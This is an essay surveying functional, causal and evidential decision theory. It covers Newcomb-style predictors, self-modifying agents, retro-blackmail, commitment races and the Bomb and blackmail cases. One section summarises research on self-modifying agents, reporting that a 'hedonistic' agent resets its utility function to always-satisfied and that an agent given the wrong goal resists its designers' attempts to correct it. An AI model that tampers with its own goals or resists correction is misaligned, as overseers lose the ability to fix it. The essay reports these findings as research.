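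Demski, replying to MacAskill, proposes that a theory should get the highest expected utility according to the prior for the problem at hand. MacAskill objects with an example. Suppose your prior said that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus. Judged by your prior, it seems you should choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski responds that we should compare policies. "Eat whichever I turn out to like" does better by the prior than "eat avocado whatever happens", and following it now means eating hummus. This is a good answer to the sandwich example. Demski's standard also makes the claim about utility precise, but only relative to a prior and a description of the problem, so it doesn't produce an algorithm that is best in every world.

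Greene defends what he calls success-first decision theories, which aim to bring rationality and success closer together and don't start from any particular account of expected utility. He counts the theories of Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham among them. FDT has much the same aim. According to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares think we should judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent.

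Greene takes his method from Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms win a prize if they both name the same side of a coin. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either side, so the players should pick at random, which wins half the time. Most people say "heads", and they win far more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule the players can find is a rational rule, whatever justification they give for it. Greene thinks decision theorists should first find out which theories succeed, then look for foundations.

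Greene's tests remove the effects of false beliefs, limited ability and luck, and they also exclude rewards that refer essentially to the agent's theory. If someone poisoned all the patients who received a flu drug, their deaths wouldn't show that the drug was ineffective. Similarly, if a demon kills CDT agents, their deaths aren't evidence about the quality of CDT's advice. Greene's rule is clearer than an appeal to intuitive fairness, but it doesn't obviously exclude the game with the FDT agent's copy, where the reward depends on the copy's theory and not on the player's.

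The method also reveals faults in theories that share its aim. A McClennen-style resolute chooser that learns of the prediction only after it is made has made no resolution, so it two-boxes. Meacham's cohesive theory, read causally, ranks strategies by the beliefs the agent started with, before it had any evidence, even about the date. If the predictor made its forecast at noon on 1 July 2017, a one-boxing strategy ranks higher only when those initial beliefs include more than about a 0.1% chance that the agent is located before then. Greene doubts that this chance has a definite value, and suggests that FDT may avoid the problem because it doesn't depend on causation or time. But Greene's own causal test starts when the agent can first adopt a theory. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, Greene thinks the experiment is about whatever produced the agent, not how rationally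 the agent decides.

Greene suspects that no theory is best even across all the appropriate tests. He thinks the rational act in a given problem is the one recommended by a theory that does best in that problem. This view lets him accept most of what MacAskill says about the world. It also weakens the case for FDT, because any theory that one-boxes would pass the test in Newcomb's problem. FDT's advantage would have to be that its single rule does well in many different problems.

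### When two processes run the same algorithm

To apply that rule, an FDT agent has to know which things in the world depend on its algorithm's output. MacAskill argues that FDT's distinction between dependence and mere correlation is arbitrary. Suppose some physical condition makes people likely to one-box and also, through an unthinking mechanism, causes money to appear in the large box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose instead that someone predicts from the condition that you will one-box and puts the money in. FDT then presumably recommends one-boxing. We can vary this second case so that the person understands less and less of what they are doing. At some point a tiny physical change must switch FDT's recommendation from one-boxing to two-boxing.

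Switching isn't a fault in itself. EDT switches from two-boxing to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, but around that point the two options are worth almost the same. The trouble for FDT is that if a process either runs your algorithm or doesn't, the advantage of one-boxing jumps from −$1,000 to $979,000 all at once. An agent that gives probability π to the forecast's depending on its output would calculate the advantage as

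π × $979,000 − (1 − π) × $1,000 = $980,000π − $1,000

This rises smoothly and passes zero when π is about 0.1%. It is a reasonable answer for an agent that isn't sure which side of the line a process is on, though it assumes that such a line exists.

MacAskill denies this with an example of two calculators, an ordinary one and one from a foreign country that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336. If the minus sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If the sign marks a positive number there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that there are really only two physical processes, and that which algorithm they run depends on how we interpret them.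 The same would apply to an agent and a predictor's simulation of it.

This challenges a central claim of FDT. Soares and Levinstein write that when an FDT agent imagines its function returning a different output, it also imagines a change in everything that implements the function. If we interpret physical processes generously enough, a great many things could count as implementing it. MacAskill imagines that some process in the US economy happens to match the agent's algorithm. The agent would then have to think about the economy before deciding how many boxes to take.

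The calculators themselves aren't much of a problem. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Bentham's Bulldog's essay suggests that two processes are relevantly the same if knowing the output of one helps you work out the output of the other. The foreign calculator passes this test, because you can get one output from the other by changing the sign. Similarly, a predictor could write "2" in its notes when it expects one box and "1" when it expects two, and an agent who knew the code would have just as much reason to one-box. The commenter admits that the test works only for calculations hard enough for a shortcut to be noticeable. An agent deciding what to do faces such a calculation, since it doesn't yet know its own answer. Another reader cites the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation, and says that the two calculators run one algorithm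 with different labels.

Bentham's Bulldog repeats the calculator argument but has a better one about algorithms that are similar but not identical. A realistic predictor doesn't run an exact copy of your algorithm. Suppose yours returns "one-box", so it is mathematically impossible for it to return "two-box". Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether the predictor's algorithm would also have returned "two-box" if yours had.

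FDT needs a kind of dependence between different algorithms that is more than correlation, and its defenders haven't said what it is. If FDT just asks how likely the predictor's algorithm is to return "two-box" given that yours does, it becomes updateless EDT, which one-boxes even when the predictor bases its prediction on a gene. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help either. Suppose an algorithm checks whether people have a certain lesion, and if they do, it damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Smoking is now correlated with an algorithm's output, so the revised theory recommends not smoking, which is the result FDT was meant to avoid.

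Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT gives hardly any advice, but this goes too far, since he allows an exception for exact copies. One commenter replies that causal graphs have the same problem, because Pearl's definitions of causation are also circular. But researchers can often test a causal graph by experiment, which is the advantage MacDermott and colleagues saw in CDT.

### Pragmatic FDT

A proposal from July 2026, called pragmatic FDT, tries to do without any general theory of when two algorithms are the same. It asks only whether the agent can find a match between its own decisions and some other process, check it, and gain by using it. A match φ is a way of relabelling inputs and outputs. If f is the agent's function from inputs to acts and g is the other process, they match when

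g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input x in the range that matters. The two calculators match, with φ leaving the sums alone and changing the sign of the answers. A match can also be partial. Thermostats made by rival firms may have no parts in common and still agree on when to turn on the heating. The agent then decides in four steps:

1. It works out what CDT recommends and the expected utility of doing it. This is the default.
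2. It searches for likely matches between its decision process and other parts of the world.
3. For each match, it finds the policy that would do best if choosing the policy also set what the matching process does. It weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as CDT says.
4. It adopts the best policy it has found if this beats the default. If nothing does, it follows CDT.

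Suppose a CDT agent expects to two-box and thinks there is a 1% chance that the large box is full. Two-boxing is then worth $11,000. The agent later finds evidence that the predictor runs a perfect simulation of it, and gives this a 50% probability. One-boxing is now worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $505,000, so the agent one-boxes.

To find out whether a match is real, the agent can compare source code, feed both processes a wide range of inputs, or test the predictor's record with randomised trials, for example by varying the contents of the small box. If the small box held $2,000,000, almost everyone would take both boxes, and a simulator would predict this. A predictor that went by a gene would still expect carriers to one-box. Where the agent can run such tests, it can distinguish prediction from correlation, which is the distinction Bentham's Bulldog asked for. Nobody has found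 a match with the US economy that an agent could use, so the agent can ignore it.

Pragmatic FDT accepts MacAskill's point that the advice switches, and adds that it can switch more than once. The agent two-boxes against a predictor that goes by nationality and one-boxes against a good simulator. If the agent becomes clever enough to tell whether it is being simulated, it two-boxes again whenever it is real. Pragmatic FDT also says that the agent should usually two-box against a shrewd human with good instincts. That doesn't seem to follow from the four steps, because with $1,000,000 at stake against $1,000, one-boxing is better even if the probability of a match is only slightly above 0.1%.

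The repair tells the agent to suppose that if a function returned something else, a matching process would change too, but it doesn't explain what would be true in that case. This is a sensible rule for using FDT, though someone who doubts that an agent can control a prediction already made will see no reason to accept it. The rule can also fail in new ways, such as against a predictor that rewards the agent for choosing the policy it ranks second.

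More importantly, the right choice now depends on how good the agent is at finding matches. Two agents with the same utilities could face the same predictor and rationally choose differently because only one noticed that the predictor was simulating it. The other would follow CDT and take both boxes.

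## What an agent would become if it could rewrite itself

Pragmatic FDT has an agent follow causal decision theory (CDT) unless it notices that something else is running its algorithm. A CDT agent that could edit its own source code might not need anyone to give it such a rule. It could use CDT to choose a better algorithm, much as it would use CDT to decide to take the one-boxing pill. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* calls the algorithm it would choose "son-of-CDT". Son-of-CDT treats some predictions as FDT does and others as CDT does, depending on when they were made, so it still matters which theory the agent started with.

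### Two scans and a rewrite

Suppose a CDT agent cares only about money and, on Tuesday, gains the ability to rewrite itself. On Thursday it will face two Newcomb problems with the usual sums, each with a different predictor. One predictor scanned the agent on Monday, and the other will scan it on Wednesday. Both predict perfectly, and the Monday scan is enough to work out how the agent will rewrite itself on Tuesday and what the new algorithm will choose on Thursday.

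On Tuesday the agent compares four possible successors. Let q be its probability that the Monday predictor fills the large box.

| What the successor does | Value by CDT's reckoning on Tuesday | What such agents get |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes in both problems | $1,000,000q + $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Two-boxes for the Monday scan, one-boxes for the Wednesday scan | $1,000,000q + $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
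| One-boxes for the Monday scan, two-boxes for the Wednesday scan | $1,000,000q + $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxes in both problems | $1,000,000q + $2,000 | $2,000 |

The agent uses the same q in every row, because nothing it does on Tuesday can affect a scan from Monday. Two-boxing in the problem that uses Monday's scan therefore seems to add $1,000, so the agent installs the successor in the second row. It ends up with $999,000 more than a CDT agent that doesn't modify itself, and $999,000 less than an agent that one-boxes in both problems.

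If both predictors are right with probability p, son-of-CDT still expects a total of $1,001,000 whatever p is, because their mistakes help it against the Monday predictor as much as they hurt it against the Wednesday one. An agent that one-boxes in both problems expects $2,000,000p, which is more whenever p is above 50.05%.

The agent's choice depends on when the predictor got its information. If the Monday predictor waited until Thursday morning to make a forecast from its scan, and filled the box a minute before the agent arrived, the agent would still two-box, because its rewrite isn't among the causes of the scan. The agent treats the two predictors differently even though both foresee the rewrite and know which algorithm will make the choice. Timing matters in the same way for copies of the agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma. After the rewrite, the agent cooperates with a copy made on Wednesday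 and defects against a copy made on Monday, even though the Monday copy rewrites itself in the same way when it gets the chance.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the general rule. An agent that rewrites itself at time t will choose an algorithm that always does what would have been best according to a causal assessment made at t. In the notation used earlier for Lewis's version of CDT, the successor follows the policy f with the highest value of

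EU(f) = Σ P_t(K) × U(K & f)

Here K ranges over accounts of what did and didn't depend causally on the agent at time t, and P_t gives the probabilities it had then. The agent doesn't have to foresee any particular problem. If it gets lost in the desert on Friday, it will pay the driver, because the driver judged its face after the rewrite. Because it will go on judging policies from Tuesday's standpoint, it also has no reason to rewrite itself again, unless someone offers a prize for running a particular algorithm.

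Other correlations arise without anyone scanning or copying the agent. Arbital's opening example is an election in which many voters reason in much the same way. An FDT agent may vote because its decision is correlated with theirs. Son-of-CDT usually won't vote, because the voters were already alike before the agent rewrote itself, so it counts only the effect of its own vote.

### The claim that other agents would imitate a timeless one

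In his paper on timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky claims that a causal or evidential agent able to modify itself would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. He argues for this using two characters, Gloria and Reena. Gloria always makes the choice that it is best to be disposed to make. Reena is a causal agent who can make binding resolutions. If Reena knows that she will face Newcomb's problem, she resolves to one-box. If she knows only that she might face some problem of this kind without warning, she can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do in her place. Yudkowsky concludes that this resolution turns Reena wholly into Gloria.

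That follows if every predictor examines Reena after she has resolved, and in his argument she does look ahead to predictors who have yet to move. But if some of them have already scanned her, she will add an exception for those cases, since she calculates that it gains her $1,000 each time. So the claim about a large class of problems is right, but Reena doesn't become Gloria. Yudkowsky does allow that a causal agent might prefer some third algorithm to both its present one and a version patched to one-box, and son-of-CDT is such an algorithm.

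### Retro-blackmail

In the example with two scans, son-of-CDT still ends up with more money than it started with. But Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which the same blind spot lets someone rob the agent.

They begin with ordinary blackmail. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, has written a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The virus does nothing for a day after its release, and the agent can stop it in that time by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay. (Even a researcher who didn't mind risk would need to think payment more than 60% likely, because refusal costs the researcher $150 million and payment brings in only $100 million.)

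Once the virus is out, a CDT agent would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays. The researcher can foresee this, and so releases the virus. An agent that would refuse never receives the demand and loses nothing. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself before the researcher gets its code will therefore make itself refuse.

In retro-blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original source code. The agent knows this, and it can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher uses the original code to work out whether it will do so. Let r be the agent's probability that the researcher releases the virus:

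- Rewrite itself to refuse: −$150 million × r
- Leave itself as it is: −$100 million × r

A CDT agent treats r as fixed, since its rewrite can't affect the code that the researcher is reading. Rewriting itself then looks worse than staying the same whenever r is above zero, so the agent doesn't do it. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent certain of being blackmailed would pay $49 million to avoid having the patch installed. An agent that expected the researcher's model of it to produce the same decision it made would install the patch and lose nothing.

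Giving the CDT agent an earlier opportunity to rewrite itself wouldn't help. Its original code existed before it made any decisions, so whenever the agent considers protecting itself against people who have that code, it will judge that it is too late.

The example requires the researcher to rely on the old code. If the agent could send its new code and knew that the researcher would read it before deciding, the rewrite would cause r to fall, and a CDT agent would rewrite itself. The researcher therefore has a good reason not to read the new code.

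Soares and Fallenstein say that evidential decision theory (EDT) is unstable in a similar way and for similar reasons, but they don't work through a case. The termite letter from XOR blackmail can serve as an example. Before any letter arrives, an EDT agent can see that a policy of refusing loses less money, so it will rewrite itself to refuse. After a letter has arrived, rewriting itself to refuse would be evidence that the house has termites, so it doesn't, and it pays. Its choice depends on when it learned something, not on when the predictor did. It would do well in retro-blackmail if it could rewrite itself before finding out whether the researcher had released the virus, because its decision to rewrite itself would be evidence that the researcher's model of it had decided the same. EDT can therefore repair more of its faults than CDT can, but not in problems where the agent sees the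 evidence before it can rewrite itself.

### Does it count against a theory that it would replace itself?

Many people in this literature think it counts against a decision theory if an agent following it would choose to replace it. According to Arbital, CDT's defenders are left with two subjects, one about how to decide rationally and the other about which irrational algorithm a rational agent should force on its future self. FDT needs only one. Arbital also notes that people who came to decision theory from computer science find it especially damning if a program's output is to get rid of the program.

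But a theory can recommend its own replacement without being wrong, as Yudkowsky himself showed with an example called the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence offers you $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B. It can watch your thoughts, and it will kill your daughter unless you choose alphabetically. Taking box A to save her doesn't count, because you would still be thinking about consequences. An agent that can edit its own code should add an exception that makes it choose alphabetically in this one case, and Yudkowsky says he would think less of an algorithm that refused. This doesn't show that alphabetical order is a better guide to action than expected utility.

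It can be rational to become almost any kind of agent if a powerful enough predictor rewards it. Even an FDT agent would turn itself into an EDT agent to win the mind-reader's prize. Every theory based on results will sometimes recommend its own replacement, so the argument needs a criterion for which replacements count.

Yudkowsky counts an agent's wish to replace its decision theory against that theory only if a fair problem prompts the wish. Newcomb's problem therefore counts against CDT, since a CDT agent would want to replace its theory before facing it. The Alphabetical Box is unfair by his test, so it counts against no theory. A causalist can answer with a narrower test of fairness, under which payoffs may depend only on acts the agent has performed. Yudkowsky accepts that a CDT agent would never want to replace its theory in such problems. Under each theory, an agent would keep that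 theory in problems that contain only what it takes into account, so the argument from self-replacement can't settle which test is right. Yudkowsky needs a separate reason for including problems with predictors. His best one is that people do face such problems, as the hitchhiker does.

An agent's willingness to keep its decision theory is also weak evidence for that theory. An agent that chose its decision theory alphabetically would never change it, because "alphabetical" comes before "causal", "evidential" and "functional". Yudkowsky also imagines a causal agent so proud of its clear thinking that no amount of money could persuade it to think differently. Its theory is stable only because the agent values the theory for its own sake. Son-of-CDT is stable too, but it gives in to retro-blackmail. Arbital accepts that stability isn't enough and treats it as one of several considerations,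 along with how well a theory's followers do and whether they need to believe anything false.

The argument also supports FDT less than people often suppose. A CDT agent would replace its algorithm with son-of-CDT, so if that choice is evidence for any algorithm, it is evidence for son-of-CDT. If it isn't evidence, then the fact that CDT agents would change is not much of an objection to CDT.

Retro-blackmail does rule out one excuse that causalists have offered, that CDT's followers would do fine if they had better self-control. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blamed Eve's losses on her inability to bind herself, and one might say the same of two-boxers who end up poor. But the agent in retro-blackmail can bind itself at any time, at no cost, and it still pays $100 million.

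This won't much trouble a convinced two-boxer. To a causalist, the agent that declines to rewrite itself is, like the two-boxer, making the best of a forecast it can't influence. Schwarz adds that committing yourself to one-boxing beforehand turns your later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything, so we can't learn anything about how to decide from its success. That description fits someone who has locked the small box away better than it fits an agent that has rewritten its standards and still thinks about its options on Thursday.

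#### Whether the date matters to people

Schmied proposes committing now to whatever it would have been good to commit to, and he thinks people can ignore the date of that commitment. He says nobody has been predicting people closely enough for it to matter. A predictor working from old information would have to distinguish someone who was going to make the commitment from someone who was going to adopt FDT, and the two behave alike in nearly every situation.

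For everyday purposes he is probably right. An old friend deciding whether to lend you money may rely on what you were like ten years ago, but could not have known then whether you would one day make an exception for opinions formed before your commitment. If the friend would have trusted you equally either way, you lose nothing by making the exception. How accurate a prediction must be for the exception to hurt you depends on the stakes. With Newcomb's sums, you lose on average if being someone who would make the exception lowers the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. A computer program is in a much worse position than a person, because somebody may still have its first version on a disk.

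Schmied at first made one exception for people. Some writers think that we should cooperate with distant civilisations that reason as we do, in the hope that they are doing the same. A causal agent's commitment can't influence those civilisations, so son-of-CDT wouldn't cooperate with them. After an exchange with a reader, Schmied decided that the case depends on whether you treat your choice as connected with theirs, not on when you commit. Another commenter replied that it could still matter how much of what you have learned you are willing to set aside, such as your reasons for thinking that values like yours are common in the universe.

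### Formal models of self-modification

Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 that he had never seen a formal framework for calculating how much one decision algorithm is worth compared with another. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, developed one for a related question, which is when an agent able to rewrite itself would leave itself alone. Their agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it chooses an ordinary act and also the policy, or the utility function, that it will have at the next step. Whether it changes itself depends on how it values the future:

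| Type of agent | Judges the future by | Expects future acts to come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either policy | Gives itself a utility function that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Doesn't care whether it changes, so may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

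Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it reset its own utility function, so that every situation gets the highest score. A hedonistic agent uses the bug and stops caring about chess. A realistic agent sees that its future self would lose games, which is bad by its present standard, and leaves the function alone. It values an act a combined with a new policy π′ as

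Q(a, π′) = E[u + γ × V(π′)]

where u is the utility of the next step, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and V(π′) is how good it would be, by the present utility function, to let π′ take over. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose acts just as good, by the original utility function, as those the original policy would have chosen. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent actually gets into. (It isn't always welcome. If the designers gave the agent the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it.)

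This seems to contradict son-of-CDT, in which an agent with a fixed goal would choose to rewrite itself. The conclusions differ because Everitt and colleagues assume modification-independence, which means that what the agent observes next may depend on its past acts and observations, but not on which policies it has installed. They describe this assumption as mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals are reasonably secure. A predictor that reads the agent's algorithm violates the assumption.

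Without the assumption, the theorem is false. A realistic agent in the Newcomb problem with the Wednesday scan is a counterexample. On Tuesday the agent installs a one-boxing policy, since this will cause the predictor to fill the box. On Thursday that policy leaves behind $1,000 that the original policy, still judging acts by what they cause, would have taken. The model is even less suited to the Monday scan. It records each policy that the agent installs, but not the one it started with, so the agent's beliefs about what it will see can't refer to a forecast made by reading its original code.

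Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens to the theorem when the agent is slightly imperfect. They find that it depends on the imperfection. An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal, slightly wrong beliefs or slightly wrong discounting loses a limited amount of value, and the limit doesn't grow over time. An agent that sometimes picks an act worse than the best one, by up to ε, can do far more harm to itself. In the worst case its loss after t steps is

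min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

The reason is discounting. When the agent evaluates a rewrite today, a loss t steps ahead is multiplied by about γ^t, so a rewrite that will be disastrous later can look like a small mistake now. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can get at most 1 unit of utility per step, its total discounted future utility is at most 10. With ε at 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1 by the 45th, and all 10 by the 67th. An equally small error in the agent's goal could reduce its utility by no more than 0.2 at any time. These figures are upper bounds, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly.

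Like Everitt and colleagues, they assume that rewriting has no direct effect on the world outside the agent, so neither paper addresses what an agent should become when others react to its algorithm. Both papers do show that, even without predictors, a good goal doesn't ensure that an agent will rewrite itself well. *Understanding Trust* is closer to the theories at issue here. In it, Demski examines which properties of an agent persist as it changes itself over time and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory (UDT).

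### Commitment races

Son-of-CDT does better the earlier the agent rewrites itself, because each day of delay adds to the scans that son-of-CDT will treat as beyond its influence. This gives the agent a reason to hurry, but when several agents can commit themselves and react to each other's commitments, hurrying can be disastrous for all of them.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, calls this a commitment race. It arises among agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care, for example, whether their present options result from someone's past bad behavior. If you commit before such an agent does, its best option is to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit as soon as possible, but Kokotajlo warns that committing too soon can be disastrous.

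Suppose two agents have $10 to divide. Each can commit itself to taking $9 or wait to see what the other does. An agent that waits and finds that the other has committed itself will accept $1. If both wait, they split the money evenly, and if both commit themselves, neither gets anything. Let p be the probability that the other agent waits:

- Commit: p × $9 + (1 − p) × $0 = $9p
- Wait: p × $5 + (1 − p) × $1 = $1 + $4p

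Committing is better if p, the chance that the other agent waits, is above 0.2. So if each agent thinks there is even a 25% chance that the other will wait, both commit and both get nothing. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each agent commits 80% of the time and expects only $1.80, compared with $5 from an even split.

An agent that learns of the other's commitment before making its own will settle for $1, so it may prefer not to find out, just as the researcher preferred not to read the agent's new code. This makes matters worse, because agents then make the earliest commitments when they know least about each other. Son-of-CDT has a further weakness. If someone read its original code before Tuesday and demanded $9 on that basis, son-of-CDT will treat the demand as something it can't influence and accept $1.

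FDT and UDT remove part of the problem. An FDT agent facing an exact copy of itself knows that if it demands $9, so will the copy, so it asks for $5. But two agents with different algorithms can still race. Arbital's example is the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a way to divide $10 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The responder would like to be as unyielding as a rock with "reject all under $9" written on it, and the proposer would like to be a rock that offers $1. If both succeed, the offer is rejected and neither gets anything. One reader of Schmied's essay, after following its instruction to commit to whatever would have been good, wondered whether that meant always demanding $9 in this game.

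Arbital sets out a tentative way for such agents to avoid the worst outcome. The responder decides what division it thinks fair, say $5 each, and always accepts that much or more. It accepts a lower offer of q dollars with probability

(5 / (10 − q))^1.01

An offer of $4 then has about an 83% chance of being accepted and is worth $4.99 on average to the proposer. An offer of $1 has about a 55% chance and is worth $4.97. The proposer does best by offering $5, so it gains nothing from being the first to commit to a low offer. If the proposer honestly disagrees about what is fair and offers $4, the two of them lose the money only about one time in six, whereas two rocks lose it every time.

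This works only if the two agents have roughly the same idea of a fair share, and according to Arbital, nobody has yet derived a fair share from first principles. A responder that sincerely thought $9 was its fair share would usually turn down an even split. An agent might also profit from making itself sincerely think this, if it did so before the other agent had settled on its own idea of a fair share.

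## Whether to carry out a policy after seeing its cost

An agent that rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game gives up money. A policy of rejecting low offers may still be good, because proposers who foresee the refusal make better offers. But when a proposer makes a low offer anyway, the agent knows exactly how much money it will lose by refusing.

MacAskill thinks an agent in that position should take the money. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of the state of the world and the utility of each act should choose the act with the most utility. He thinks every plausible decision theory should respect the principle, because such a choice doesn't require a theory of expected utility. CDT and EDT respect it, but FDT does not.

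### Bomb

In MacAskill's example, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will go off if the agent takes that box, burning it slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to find out which box it would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted the agent would take Right, and put nothing there if she predicted it would take Left. She gets this wrong once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life. It is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict its behaviour again.

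CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left and burns to death. It reasons that if its algorithm returned "Left" here, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and put nothing in the box.

Let D be the size of the loss, in dollars, that death would be to the agent. Whatever its policy, the agent can take Left for free if it sees that Left is empty, so the two policies differ only in what it does on seeing a bomb:

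| On seeing a bomb in Left | Chance of seeing one | Loss once it has | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 10⁻²⁴ | D | D × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Take Right | Almost 1 | $100 | Almost $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy if D, the dollar loss that would be as bad as death, is less than about $10²⁶. If D is $1 billion, the policy has an expected cost of 10⁻¹³ cents. If D were high enough to make taking Right the better policy, the agent would never cross a road to collect $100, because the small risk of being killed would outweigh the money.

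MacAskill's example needs a predictor who sometimes makes mistakes, because if she never did, an agent with the policy of taking Left would never see a bomb. But the rarer her mistakes are, the better that policy looks in advance.

MacAskill expects some readers to object that a rational agent is never completely certain of anything about the world. He replies that an agent is certain of whatever counts as its evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty. But in this example it is hard for the agent to be even nearly certain that the bomb is real. If it knows it would take Left, it should think it much more likely that it is hallucinating the bomb than that such a good predictor made a mistake. Or it might conclude that the predictor was never that good, in which case the bomb is probably real. These doubts favour different boxes, and the example works only if we stipulate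 that the agent has neither.

### What the simulation sees

MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated agent sees a bomb, and one commenter on his essay points out that this matters a lot. Suppose the simulation sees an empty Left box. It takes Left, since that is free, and the predictor leaves the real box empty unless she makes a mistake. A real agent that sees a bomb therefore knows that she made a mistake. Its response to the bomb didn't influence her prediction, because the simulation never saw one. The commenter concludes that UDT recommends taking Right in this version, which leaves no disagreement.

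The two sides disagree only if the predictor predicted what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. The note raises a similar difficulty, because if the simulation has to read the same note as the real agent, the predictor must write it before she knows the result, and so she can't say in it where the bomb is. She can solve this by showing the simulation a bomb and a note that gives its location, and then setting up both for the real agent only if the simulation takes Right.

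Schmied rewrote the case in 2026 to remove the ambiguity. In his version, Bomb*, both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see the bomb. The predictor has predicted what the agent would do in exactly this situation, and is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. He also replaces the $100, which would be of little use to the last person in the universe, with a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up.

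Schmied also leaves out the simulation, which blocks the reply, familiar from Newcomb's problem, that the agent may be the simulation. If there were a simulation, an agent with the policy of taking Left would hardly ever see a real bomb, while its simulation would always see one, so an agent that saw a bomb might not be certain that it was real.

The reply is weaker than it seems, even if the agent cares what happens to its real counterpart. If the agent expects to take Left, it thinks it is almost certainly the simulation. Taking Right would then cause the predictor to put a bomb in front of a real agent that will take Left. If the agent expects to take Right, it thinks it is about equally likely to be real or simulated, so taking Left carries about a 50% chance of burning to death. An agent that judges one act at a time could therefore settle on either box. The reply gives a selfish agent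 no reason to take Left, so it should take Right. Bentham's Bulldog, who repeats MacAskill's objection, adds that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case a conscious agent knows that it is real.

### Schwarz's blackmail case

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He published his objections in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his main example, which is less exotic than Bomb, you have done something that will ruin you if it becomes public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely well, but not perfectly. You are certain you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone else.

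Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz can't see how this is relevant to someone who has already received one.

A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that FDT will recommend paying if the blackmailer is fallible enough. Suppose the blackmailer threatens a proportion e of the people who would refuse, and the same proportion fails to threaten those who would pay. If ruin costs L and the blackmailer demands d, refusing is the better policy when

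e × L < (1 − e) × d

If ruin costs $100,000 and the demand is $1, refusing is better only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than about one refuser in 100,000. If the error rate were 1%, an FDT agent would pay up to about $1,010. So FDT recommends paying blackmailers of ordinary skill, as Schwarz does. Schwarz accepts that the answer depends on the error rate, but his objection needs only one possible blackmailer accurate enough for FDT to recommend ruin over paying a dollar, and there clearly could be one.

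Nearly all the benefit of a policy of refusing blackmail comes from cases in which the blackmailer makes no threat, so you have nothing to refuse. Schwarz objects to calling this benefit the expected utility of refusing. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should say the agent supposes that FDT recommends refusing, not that the agent refuses. This useful correction makes it easier to see how far FDT departs from theories that assess an act by what would happen if the agent performed it.

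The supposition can also involve events before the agent was born. In another of Schwarz's examples, you know that having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, you might never have been born. Suppose a good life is worth 100 to you, a miserable one 60 and never existing 0, and let π be the probability that your father's choice depended on the same output as yours. Under FDT, having no children is worth 100(1 − π) and having them is worth 60, so FDT recommends having them if π is above 0.4. CDT and EDT agents take their existence as given, so they have no children and get the good life worth 100.

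One commenter objects that the comparison is unfair because an FDT agent's existence depends on FDT's advice and a CDT agent's does not. Another argues that your father can't have faced the same choice, since his decision affected whether you would exist but not whether he would. Schwarz replies that he assumed only that you have reason to think your father faced the same choice. That is enough for the example, though readers who can't imagine such evidence may reasonably put π well below 0.4.

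### Changing the agent's values instead

Schwarz agrees that people who resist blackmail have an advantage, and that evolution might have favoured them. But he points out that they can resist without a new decision theory. Someone with enough pride would rather be ruined than give a blackmailer a dollar, and under CDT such a person should refuse.

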